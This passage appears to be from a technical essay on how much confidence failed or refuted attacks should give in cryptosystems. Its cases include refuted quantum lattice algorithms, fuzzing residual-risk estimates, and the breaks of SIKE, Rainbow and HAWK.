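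The argument is indirect. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to fail to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right. Here "right" means consistent with all past and future observations. Dawid and colleagues prove that the failure raises the probability that the theory is right under five conditions:

- For someone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one would be no further evidence about the theory.
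- The difficulty of the search, which includes the scientists' cleverness and resources, is independent of the number of alternatives.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- A larger number never makes the theory more likely to be right.
- For at least one pair of numbers that both have some probability, the larger makes the theory strictly less likely to be right and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure strictly less likely.

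The proof compares every pair of possible numbers, $i$ and $k$. Write $T$ for the theory being right and $F$ for the failed search. Let $y_i$ be the probability that there are $i$ alternatives, $d_j$ the probability of difficulty $j$, $t_i$ the probability of $T$ given $i$ alternatives, and $f_{ij}$ the probability of $F$ given both. Then

$$P(T,F) - P(T)P(F) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,k,j} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj}).$$

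The two brackets never have opposite signs, because the smaller number of alternatives favours both the theory and the failure. So no term is negative, and the last condition ensures that at least one is positive. A second theorem covers the possibility of infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reasoner isn't certain of it.

In the security version, the alternatives are attack classes that would break the system, and the theory is that none exist. The theorem is then almost trivial, since an unbreakable system would survive any search. The size of the effect matters more, and Dawid and colleagues admit that it may be small. A failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for present-day scientists, possibly more than it supports the theory.

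Suppose there is a 50% chance that a working attack of a new kind exists. If it exists, it is equally likely to be easy to find, in which case a search finds it 80% of the time, or hard to find, in which case a search finds it 5% of the time. After one failed search, the probability that no such attack exists rises from 50% to 63%. But if one does exist, the probability that it is the hard kind rises from 50% to 83%. A second search by the same people would then find an existing attack only 18% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the first. Each failure therefore makes the next one less informative, as it did for attackers of unknown skill.

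Dawid's later paper *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) accepts that the argument isn't significant on its own. Someone who already thinks it quite likely that scientists weren't diligent or clever enough will mostly take the failure to find alternatives as confirmation of that view. The remedy is to add the research programme's track record. If other theories from the programme that were accepted for similar reasons usually passed their later tests, then the scientists probably weren't overlooking many alternatives. For cryptosystems, the matching evidence would be how often designs that survived expert review were later broken.

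The philosopher Tushar Menon argued that the no alternatives argument is significant only with implausibly tuned prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field, which makes the field's track record even more important. In *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, Van Basshuysen objected that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that non-empirical evidence can confirm a theory. This objection is weaker in cryptography, where a failed attack directly tests the claim that the system is secure.

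*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) points out that cautious scientists rarely use the strong form of the argument, and say only that a theory is the best of the available alternatives. That weaker claim may be enough for a standards body choosing between encryption schemes, but the people who use the chosen scheme need it to be secure, and the best candidate may still be insecure.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind

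Statistics offers a way to put a number on what a search has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each Enigma key was a group of three letters from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next message would use a group the codebreakers hadn't yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, is

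$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of finds so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose a red team records 50 successful attacks on a chatbot and sorts them into eight kinds, which occurred 20, 12, 8, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three kinds occurred only once, so the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is about 3/50, or 6%. This is because, if the attacks came in random order, any of the 50 could have come last, and the last one would have been new only if it was the only example of its kind, which is true of three of them.

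*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, tests the estimate on a simplified simulation of Enigma. After 2,000 messages, 802 letter groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

Small samples are much less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate from $N$ independent samples is within

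$$\frac1N + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the truth. At 95% confidence this comes to 5 percentage points for 10,000 samples, but 74 points for the red team's 50. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the real error is usually smaller, as it was in the Enigma simulation. Still, nobody should put much weight on the 6%.

The estimate also needs some finds to work with. If no attack has ever succeeded, there are no kinds to count.

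### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers can estimate an upper limit on the chance of a failure they have not yet seen. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, which often indicate security flaws. A fuzzing tool may run for weeks without causing one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed counting something much more common than crashes, the paths that inputs take through the program's code. It treats each path as a species and applies the mathematics ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see in a forest. The first crashing input would also count as a new species, so the chance that the next input reaches a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it causes the first crash, which Böhme calls the residual risk.

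In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for 12 hours on a library that reads image files and generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash. In that time, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated residual risk was $447/63{,}600{,}000$, or about seven in a million per input. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. At 12 hours, the rule of three would have given a much smaller limit, about five in a hundred million. But that rule uses only the absence of crashes, so it doesn't reflect that the fuzzer was still reaching a new part of the program every minute or two.

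Böhme states that the estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the accompanying software can detect. Similarly, an ecologist's net misses species smaller than its mesh, and the catch contains no evidence of them. The residual risk therefore applies only to one fuzzer on one program, and gives no information about $u$, the share of doubt that lies beyond the fuzzer's reach.

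The estimate also assumes that the chance of hitting each path stays the same. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new paths and generates variations on them. Böhme's first experiments, on six programs, suggested that the resulting error was tolerable and shrank over time, though some results were surprising. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, a related forecast was that AFL would have reached 71.7% of program statements by the fifteen-minute mark. It had actually reached 83.3% by then.

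Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts, because the chance of discovering a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that Good–Turing tends to overestimate residual risk when the fuzzer doesn't adapt, because one input can reach many new pieces of code that always occur together. In the paper's illustration, a single run that visits 23 pieces of code gives an estimate of 23, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme got better results by counting the runs that contain a unique piece of code instead of counting every unique piece. With adaptive fuzzers, one existing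 estimator was at least 100 times too low on all eight programs they tested. Their own estimator was about 30 times too high on average, which is a safer error than underestimating the risk.

### When attackers choose, and when the tools change

Human attackers adapt far more than AFL does. If the red team in the earlier example now succeeds with its favourite trick another 150 times, it will have 200 finds but still only three kinds that occurred once. The estimate falls from 6% to 1.5%, even though the team has learned nothing about new kinds of attack. A team told not to repeat itself would push the estimate up just as artificially. The shuffling argument works only if the records could have come in any order, which isn't the case when a team plans each attempt around the last one.

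*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem by giving an upper limit on the chance that an AI system's next output will contain a failure of a kind not yet seen. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. They can also choose what counts as a new kind of failure, for example one that none of their existing fixes would prevent. The basic version assumes the test tasks are independent draws from the tasks the system will meet after release. An extension lets testers choose tasks in other ways, provided they know how their choices differ from real use.

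This suits accidents among ordinary users but not attacks, because nobody knows in advance what attackers will try, and they don't choose at random. A failure that affects one session in ten million may be an acceptable risk if users have to stumble on it, but an attacker who knows how to cause it can do so every time.

A new tool can make old estimates irrelevant even if they were accurate. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz software of its type. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that an AI model from Anthropic had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The flaw wasn't critical, and the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. But Tom's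 Hardware quoted Anthropic as saying that automated tools had hit the flawed code five million times without catching the problem (*Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*). The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

A Good–Turing estimate from those fuzzers could have been exactly right about the next fuzzer input and still given no indication of what the model would find. In terms of the floor, the model reached a class that earlier attempts couldn't, and failures in that class reduce doubt more. After the twenty failures that left 19.4% doubt, a twenty-first failure of the old kind would lower it only to 19.2%. A first failure with a new tool of the same power, $q = 0.1$, would lower it to 18.0%, and twenty would lower it to 5%. These figures assume that the new tool can reach everything the old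 ones missed, which nobody could know.

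## Attack claims that were announced and then refuted

Unlike the failed attempts considered so far, a flawed attack seems to work until somebody finds a mistake in it. People may then be more or less confident in the system than they were before the attack was announced.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offered a way to think about this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on estimates of very small risks. Physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth, and the paper asked how reassuring such an argument is if it might contain a mistake. Write $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the argument being sound. Then

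$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion, one such report in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and a reader without the report would have put the risk at one in ten thousand. The chance that the report is seriously mistaken and the harm occurs is then one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

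The formula also works for an argument that something is unsafe. Let $X$ now mean that a cryptosystem is breakable, and $A$ that an announced attack on it is sound. If the attack is sound, the system is breakable, so $P(X \mid A)$ is 1. A refutation reduces $P(A)$ to zero, which leaves only $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the probability that the system is breakable given that this attack doesn't work.

It is tempting to assume that this equals the probability before the announcement. That is true only if a serious flawed attack is just as likely to appear against a secure system as against a breakable one. Write $r$ for the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier such an attack is if the system is breakable. Someone who began with probability $p$ should end with

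$$\frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}.$$

If $p$ is 5% and the ratio $r$ is 2, the answer is $0.10/1.05$, or about 9.5%. If $r$ is 5, the answer is about 21%, and if $r$ is one half, it is about 2.6%.

For example, a system might have a 5% chance of being breakable before any attack is published. Over some period, specialists have a 10% chance of publishing a serious but flawed attack if the system is secure and a 20% chance if it is breakable. If it is breakable, they also have a 10% chance of publishing a sound one. When an attack appears, before anyone has checked it, the chance that it is sound is 4.5%, and the chance that the system is breakable rises to 13.6%. If the attack is then refuted, the chance that the system is breakable falls to 9.5%, so about half of the increase remains.

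$r$ may be above 1 because an attack on a system with a real weakness can go wrong only at the end. Similarly, Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor were able to fix the following year because the theorem was true and the argument was nearly right. An attack on a secure system must contain a mistake that nobody can fix, and specialists will often notice it before they publish.

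But $r$ could also be below 1, because if the system is breakable, some of the people who would otherwise have published a flawed attack will find a working one instead. And for an attack that anyone might announce against any system, strong or weak, $r$ is 1, so the update should apply only to serious claims, those that specialists can't dismiss on a first reading.

### Chen's quantum algorithm for learning with errors

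On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University published *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, as long as the errors were small enough compared with the modulus, the number at which arithmetic wraps around. Combined with Regev's theorem, the algorithm would also have approximated the length of the shortest vector in any $n$-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly $n^{4.5}$. The best factor anyone had achieved in polynomial time, with or without a quantum computer, was exponential in $n$.

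For eight days nobody could say whether the algorithm was correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* (2024) that it was plainly a serious effort, "a world away from the P=NP proofs that fill my inbox every day". He had asked the world's experts on quantum algorithms for lattices, and none was ready to give a verdict. The algorithm had nine steps and used several unfamiliar tools, and Aaronson could not find even a rough intuition for why it should work.

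The first two objections to the paper were not fatal. Smart noticed that one condition, about the existence of certain numbers with no common factors, did not seem possible to satisfy. After an exchange with Chen, loosening the condition mostly resolved the problem. Omri Shmueli published a separate note about a bug, which Chen said was not an issue. A reader who followed only these exchanges might reasonably have become more inclined to believe the paper.

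Smart also worked out which systems the attack would affect if it were correct. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, Chen's theorem required the modulus to be at least the fourth power of the error width times the square of the number of equations. Kyber has a width of about 5 and at least 768 equations, so its modulus would have to be at least about 370 million, but it is 3,329. Dilithium's modulus was too small by a factor of about 900. The condition did hold for BGV, which can use a modulus of around $2^{1024}$. BGV is a scheme for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

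Vadim Lyubashevsky told Smart about another obstacle. The algorithm needs many equations, but a real cryptosystem publishes only about as many as there are unknowns. An attacker can make more by combining the published ones, but this increases the errors and moves the problem further outside the range where the algorithm was supposed to work. Smart concluded that people should not abandon lattice cryptography because of the attack. Schneier's first reaction, in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), was more pessimistic about lattices. Schneier was suspicious of untested quantum algorithms but "not surprised at all", because cryptographers hadn't analysed lattice systems nearly enough to be confident in them.

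On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step. The first eight steps prepare a quantum state, and the ninth was supposed to extract the answer from it. Chen had wrongly believed that the state was periodic. In a note added the same day, Chen thanked them both, said there was no known fix, and withdrew the main claim.

At the RSA Conference soon afterwards, Craig Gentry, who invented the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, said in effect that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, disagreed. He considered the failed attack psychologically significant because it showed how much remained to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. In the formula, Gentry's view corresponds to a ratio of 1 and Shamir's to a higher ratio.

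Schneier sided with Shamir, and the argument for that view is fairly good. Cryptanalysts had spent decades on ordinary attacks against lattices but much less time on quantum ones, so the earlier failures had left a lot of doubt about whether quantum attacks could work. Chen's paper was evidence that people could still come up with substantially new ideas for them. Anthropic's quantum method of November 2026, though useful only in theory, is a further sign that Shamir was right. Gentry's view would be stronger for a problem that cryptanalysts had already attacked in every way they could think of.

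The practical advice hardly changed. Schneier wrote that NIST should not delay its standards and users should not delay adopting them. He also recommended systems that can easily swap one algorithm for another, and hybrid encryption, which combines several algorithms so that an attacker must break them all.

Zhang (2025), in *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, tried to repair the attack by replacing the faulty step. Apon (2025), in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, replied that the first version needed to know the answer in order to compute it, and that a later version rested on a misunderstanding of basic quantum mechanics. The current version of Zhang's paper reaches its conclusion about learning with errors only under extra assumptions. According to Fernandez (2026), in the survey *Beyond LWE*, one of them is that the algorithm receives information about an offset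 that changes from run to run. No one has an unconditional repair, and Fernandez adds that even a correct one would not apply to any parameters in use.

### Simon's algorithm for the dihedral coset problem

A dihedral group is the set of rotations and reflections that leave a regular polygon looking the same. The dihedral coset problem, which takes its name from these groups, is to find a hidden number $d$ from a supply of quantum states of the form

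$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0,x\rangle + |1,x+d\rangle\big),$$

where $x$ changes at random from one state to the next. Each state combines two numbers that are $d$ apart. Anyone who measures it directly sees one of the two numbers but never both, and since $x$ is random, one number alone is useless.

Oded Regev proved in 2002 that a fast solution to the problem would also find the shortest vector in a lattice where one vector is much shorter than the rest. That made the problem a natural target, but the best methods took more than polynomial time. Regev also showed how to solve it using a fast method for subset sum, the problem of finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total, but no such method is known for the cases required.

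In August 2026, Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed to follow Regev's plan without needing one. Daniel Simon works in the cryptography group at Amazon Web Services and devised the 1994 algorithm that inspired Shor's. The first draft was labeled "Preliminary Draft" and only sketched several important proofs. It also thanked several leading researchers for their suggestions, which some readers may have taken as endorsement. One of those researchers, Seyoon Ragavan, co-wrote the refutation, which appeared nine days after the paper became public.

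The checking was unusually open, with Daniel J. Bernstein, Elena Kirshanova, Daniel Apon, Sam Jaques and Simon himself going through the proof on a public Discord server. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, followed it in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* and predicted at the start that verification would take months, but it took little more than a week. By 9 August the group had confirmed a gap in the third of the four lemmas, or intermediate results, on which the proof rests, and had found what looked like a worse problem in the fourth. At that stage they thought the algorithm might still be correct, though the proof was inadequate. On 10 August, Apon called the third lemma false and could see no way to repair it. Simon posted a revision the next day, and Apon answered it that night with a one-page counterexample.

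Until 15 August, Simon's claim was in the same position as Chen's after the eighth day. Showing that a proof is wrong does not show that the algorithm fails, and someone might still have found a better proof. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) then proved, in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, that the algorithm itself can't work.

The reason is that it throws away too much. Early on, the algorithm measures a number called a Fourier label for each quantum state, and these labels are needed to interpret what is left. Simon's algorithm could run almost unchanged on only the most significant third of each label. Gupte and colleagues show that this third contains almost no information about the last binary digit of $d$ that the algorithm could use. As Fernandez explains the bound, if the algorithm uses $Q$ states and keeps a summary with $K$ possible values of each label,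 where a full label has $N$, then changing the last digit of $d$ changes the probabilities of the algorithm's outputs by at most

$$Q\sqrt{K/N}.$$

For Simon's algorithm, $\sqrt{K/N}$ is about $2^{-n/3}$, where $n$ is the number of binary digits in $d$. If $n$ is 1,000, the algorithm uses at least $10^{40}$ states, but the bound is still below $10^{-60}$, so the algorithm does practically no better than guessing by tossing a coin.

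The proof covers any algorithm that follows the same plan and keeps no more of the labels, so it rules out a small class of fast attacks as well as refuting one paper. Gupte and colleagues also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Bernstein (2026) noted the same day that the checked proof gives a lower bound of $2^{n/9}$ on the algorithm's computation divided by its chance of success, and estimated about $2^{2n/9}$ for an existing approach. The theorem therefore rules out a fast version of Simon's algorithm but does not by itself show that a slow version would be worse than existing approaches.

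Two days later, *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* (Guo and Yang, 2026) completed the proofs of the lemmas, but only for an algorithm that sorts its data into two sets in a way that doesn't depend on a certain measurement. Simon's algorithm uses that measurement to sort the data, so someone could have repaired all four lemmas and still not had a working attack.

Simon has not withdrawn the claim. The sixth revision, dated 7 October, adds a reply to Gupte and colleagues. Simon reads their argument as ignoring certain quantum bits, and concedes that the fourth lemma fails if one does so. But Simon maintains that ignoring them gives the wrong prediction, because the algorithm uses post-selection, keeping only the data for which an intermediate measurement came out as all zeros, and such data are exceptional.

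Fernandez found nothing in the reply that avoids the theorem. The bound applies to anything the algorithm might do with the information it has kept, including post-selection. Discarding unwanted runs can multiply a tiny advantage, but only by about the inverse of the fraction of runs that remain. By Simon's own figures, that fraction is around $1/n$, so for $n = 1{,}000$ an advantage of $10^{-60}$ might become $10^{-57}$. The October reply doesn't discuss the general form of the theorem or identify a step that the computer-checked version left out. This assessment is Fernandez's own, but the arithmetic is simple and seems right. At the end of October, the attack had been refuted, but its author still defended it.

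A refutation is also an argument, so the formula of Ord and colleagues applies to it. Lean makes an error in the proof very unlikely, but it checked a formal model of the algorithm, and people argued in ordinary prose that the model matched Simon's draft. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model doesn't match, and that if it doesn't, Simon's attack has the same 4.5% chance of being sound as the unchecked attack in the earlier example. This would add less than 0.05 percentage points to the probability that the system is breakable.

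### How much a no-go result takes back

A no-go result reduces the probability that a system is breakable because it removes one way in which the system might have been broken. Let $c$ be the share of the remaining doubt that came from the excluded class. The odds that the system is breakable, which the flawed attack multiplied by $r$, are then multiplied by $1 - c$. Starting from 5%, the results are:

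| Likelihood ratio of the flawed attack | No no-go result | It removes 10% of the doubt | It removes 50% | It removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |

With a ratio of 2, the no-go result has to halve the doubt just to bring it back to 5%. The theorem about Simon's algorithm probably doesn't do that, because it leaves open other ways to solve the dihedral coset problem, including ones that follow Regev's plan but make fuller use of the labels. It also leaves open every attack on lattices that doesn't rely on solving that problem.

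On the day of the refutation, Ivezic wrote that the assumptions under ML-KEM and ML-DSA "sit where they sat on July 30". That may still be about right, because the ratio for Simon's claim was probably close to 1. Regev's plan had been public for more than twenty years, and everybody in the field knew which part was missing. An attempt to supply it was likely sooner or later, whether or not lattices are secure. Chen's tools were much less expected, and nobody has proved that they can't work.

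### Earlier claims and what became of them

There were similar claims earlier. Lior Eldar and Peter Shor announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a variant of a lattice problem in November 2016 and withdrew it after Regev found a mistake. One commenter on Aaronson's blog recalled that the claim had seemed plausible for only a day or so. Eldar and Sean Hallgren later described an efficient quantum algorithm for another lattice problem. According to Fernandez, Léo Ducas and Wessel van Woerden then observed that a well-known method for ordinary computers already solved the same cases. In February 2022, Moore and Young (2022) claimed in *A Quantum Polynomial-Time Solution to The Dihedral Hidden Subgroup Problem* to solve a problem closely related to Simon's, and withdrew the paper after four days.

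That makes four refuted or withdrawn claims in ten years. If each had a ratio of 2 and they were independent, they would raise a 5% doubt to 46%, which is far too much. Lattices are periodic, and Shor's algorithm breaks RSA by finding a hidden period, so quantum researchers will keep trying to attack lattices in a similar way, even if it can never work. After the first such claim fails, another is fairly likely to appear whether or not lattice schemes are secure, so it should count for less.

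The speed of the refutations also affects how worried people should be while a claim still stands. In the earlier example, a new claim had a 4.5% chance of being sound. If nine in ten flawed claims of this kind are refuted within ten days, a claim that survives that long would have a 32% chance of being sound, and the system would have a 39% chance of being breakable. The nine-in-ten figure is unreliable, though, because a list of refuted claims leaves out flawed papers whose mistakes nobody has found.

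Announced attacks on older systems had more varied outcomes. Claus Schnorr, the inventor of a widely used signature scheme, published a factoring method in March 2021 and claimed in the abstract that it destroyed RSA. Ducas wrote a program to test it. The approach was not absurd, but to produce enough of the relations that factoring requires, it needed much larger lattices than Schnorr had claimed, so it did not threaten RSA. In December 2022, a team in China combined the method with a small quantum computer, factored a 48-bit number, and estimated that 372 quantum bits would be enough to factor the 2,048-bit numbers that RSA uses. But the team had no good evidence that the method would still work at that size, and the problem with Schnorr's original claim also applied to theirs.

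SHA-1 was eventually broken, even though one announced attack on it had been withdrawn. It is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and breaking it means finding a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint. Trying files at random would take about $2^{80}$ computations. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found a method that needed only about $2^{69}$. In 2009, Cameron McDonald, Philip Hawkes and Josef Pieprzyk announced that they could reduce this to $2^{52}$, but they withdrew the claim after finding that their estimate was wrong. Researchers from Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published a collision in 2017, after about $2^{63}$ computations.

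The withdrawn figure was about 2,000 times too low, but a related attack still broke SHA-1. The withdrawal was no reason to become more confident in SHA-1, because the 2005 attack was still sound. Something similar happened much faster with HAWK. A flawed attack appeared in June 2026, and a different attack that worked came only weeks later.

Cases like these are too few to calculate $r$ reliably, and people remember the striking ones. A proper estimate would need a list of all the systems that attracted a serious flawed attack, a similar group that did not, and a count of how many in each group were later broken. Even specialists don't remember all such cases. When a reader asked in April 2024 whether anyone had made a plausible claim like Chen's before, Aaronson couldn't remember one until two other readers mentioned Eldar and Shor, whose paper had come up on the same blog.

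### When a refutation restores confidence

How much confidence should return after a refutation depends on how much of the attack still works. If the mistake was only in the estimated amount of computation, as with SHA-1, the technique still works, and confidence should depend on the corrected estimate and on how fast the required computation has been falling. Schnorr's method also turned out to need more computation than claimed, but the corrected amount was no improvement on existing factoring methods, so RSA was about as safe as before.

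If someone finds a mistake in one step of an attack and the other steps are new, most of the doubt the attack added should remain at first, then shrink as people try to fix the mistake and fail. Suppose there was a 20% chance in April 2024 that a repair of Chen's algorithm existed, and a 50% chance that somebody would have found it by now if it did. If nobody has, the chance that one exists has fallen to 11%. But if researchers lost interest after the first week, the chance that somebody would have found it is much lower than 50%, and the 20% should hardly change. We can't tell from the published repairs, which for Chen's algorithm are mainly Zhang's, how many people tried privately and gave up.

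A no-go result is better than either of these because it doesn't depend on how hard people tried. It restores confidence completely only if the flawed attack gave no evidence of other weaknesses, or if the class of attacks it rules out was a large part of what had worried people.

Advice about what to install changed little in 2024 or 2026, either while the claims stood or after they were refuted. This was reasonable because the main alternative to lattice encryption for most users is to stay with RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would certainly break. Lattice encryption would still be the better choice against that threat if it had a 10% or even a 40% chance of having a quantum weakness.

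The size of the doubt matters more when deciding how much to spend on backups. If the chance that lattices are breakable goes from 5% to 9.5%, a standard based on different mathematics becomes almost twice as valuable. Ivezic also pointed out that the usual hybrid, which pairs a lattice scheme with an elliptic-curve one, would not protect against an attack like Chen's or Simon's, because the quantum computer that ran it could also run Shor's algorithm. Only a second post-quantum scheme from another family would help, and Ivezic wrote that very few organisations had one.

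## Systems broken after years without a successful attack

Some systems have survived years of failed attacks before one succeeded. A collection of such cases can't show how often this happens, since it leaves out every system that hasn't been broken. But for each case, we can check what people could reasonably have believed the day before the successful attack.

A system's age gives a rough first estimate of how much longer it will last. Littlewood and Strigini used a formula for software that gives a system that has lasted $t_0$ years a $t_0/(t_0+t)$ chance of lasting $t$ more. An eleven-year-old system would have an 8% chance of being broken within a year and a 48% chance within ten. The formula assumes that every system is eventually broken, so it underestimates how long a sound one will last. It also doesn't account for how many people have attacked the system or whether they were getting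 closer to breaking it.

### SIKE

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a new way for two computers to agree on a secret key. A larger team turned it into SIKE, which entered NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. To break it, an attacker had to find an isogeny, a kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. SIKE's keys were much smaller than those of lattice schemes. On 5 July 2022 NIST chose Kyber for standardisation and kept SIKE for further study. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key at the lowest proposed security level in about an hour on one processor core. Other researchers soon extended the attack to versions of the scheme that started from a different curve.

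The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed. Jao said afterwards that the attack needed no new mathematics and that somebody could have noticed it at any time. The people who had examined SIKE were mostly specialists in isogenies, and few of them knew the area of geometry the theorem belongs to, so their chance of finding this attack was close to zero however many of them tried.

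Supporters of SIKE had treated the failed attacks as strong evidence that it was secure. In 2021 Craig Costello of Microsoft Research published a case for it, partly on the grounds that a decade of work had hardly improved the best attacks on the isogeny problem. That was true, and the general isogeny problem still has no fast solution. But SIKE also published extra information about each secret map, which made the attacker's task easier than the general problem. Much of the decade's work had therefore been on a harder problem than the one SIKE depended on. Structured lattices raise the same worry, since problems on them may be easier than those on general lattices.

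There were warnings about the extra information. In 2016 researchers used it against people who reused their keys. Christophe Petit used it in 2017 to break lopsided variants of the scheme, and a larger group extended those attacks in 2020. None of these attacks threatened the parameter sizes that the SIKE team had proposed, so each paper looked like one more attack that SIKE had survived. Together, though, the papers showed that researchers were gradually learning to exploit the extra information.

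On 29 July 2022, a careful observer should probably have thought a break within ten years was about as likely as not, which is what age alone suggests. The small size of the field and the partial attacks were reasons for more doubt. Nobody could have predicted an attack the next day. This much doubt about SIKE was consistent with NIST's decision to wait, but not with standardising it that summer.

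### Rainbow

Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, was a signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. To break it, an attacker had to solve a system of quadratic equations in many unknowns. By July 2020 it was one of three signature schemes among NIST's finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for the smallest size in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

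An estimate based on age alone would have given Rainbow about a 6% chance of being broken within the next year, which was far too low. Attacks between 2006 and 2008 had already led the designers to change its sizes. In October 2020, Beullens estimated that new attacks made the three sizes in NIST's third round easier to break by factors of about $2^{20}$, $2^{40}$ and $2^{55}$, which put all of them below NIST's requirements. Rainbow still had a clean record in the narrow sense that nobody had recovered a key at those sizes, but its safety margin was shrinking fast.

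Beullens, who found the successful attack, had found the last big improvement before it. In the 2020 paper he had also described Rainbow in simpler terms, hoping that more cryptanalysts would work on it. A careful observer in early 2022 should have expected further improvements and been reluctant to rely on the smallest size. The attack did not break Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, the simpler 1999 scheme that Rainbow had modified for efficiency.

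Researchers found partial attacks on both SIKE and Rainbow before the schemes were broken. The partial attacks on Rainbow were much better evidence of weakness because they reduced the estimated security of the parameter sizes people were proposing to use.

### HAWK

HAWK was a signature scheme first published in 2022. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. The Hacker News reported that in May 2026 HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates NIST moved to the third round of a later signature competition.

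Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who was one of HAWK's designers, had already published a paper showing that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would weaken HAWK by letting an attacker work in roughly half as many dimensions. They wrote that this didn't affect HAWK at the time, because nobody knew of such a symmetry. It was still possible that one existed.

In June 2026 an attack on HAWK appeared that depended on heuristics, which are unproved assumptions about how a calculation will behave. The heuristics failed within days. A valid attack followed on 17 July, and on 28 July Anthropic published a stronger one. Its Mythos Preview model had found the stronger attack by locating a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had described. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the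 next day.

The published estimates show how much security HAWK lost:

| Version | Operations needed before | Operations needed after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ | about $10^{32}$ times |

Only the practice version could now actually be broken. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's program would take an average of about three hours and 42 minutes to recover a key for that version on a server with 96 cores. The larger versions were still far from breakable, but they no longer met their security targets. NIST's lowest level requires that breaking a scheme take about as much computation as finding an AES-128 key, which NIST puts at $2^{143}$ operations, and HAWK-512 was now well below that. The HAWK team could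 have doubled the sizes, but it withdrew the scheme because a HAWK that large would no longer have been competitive.

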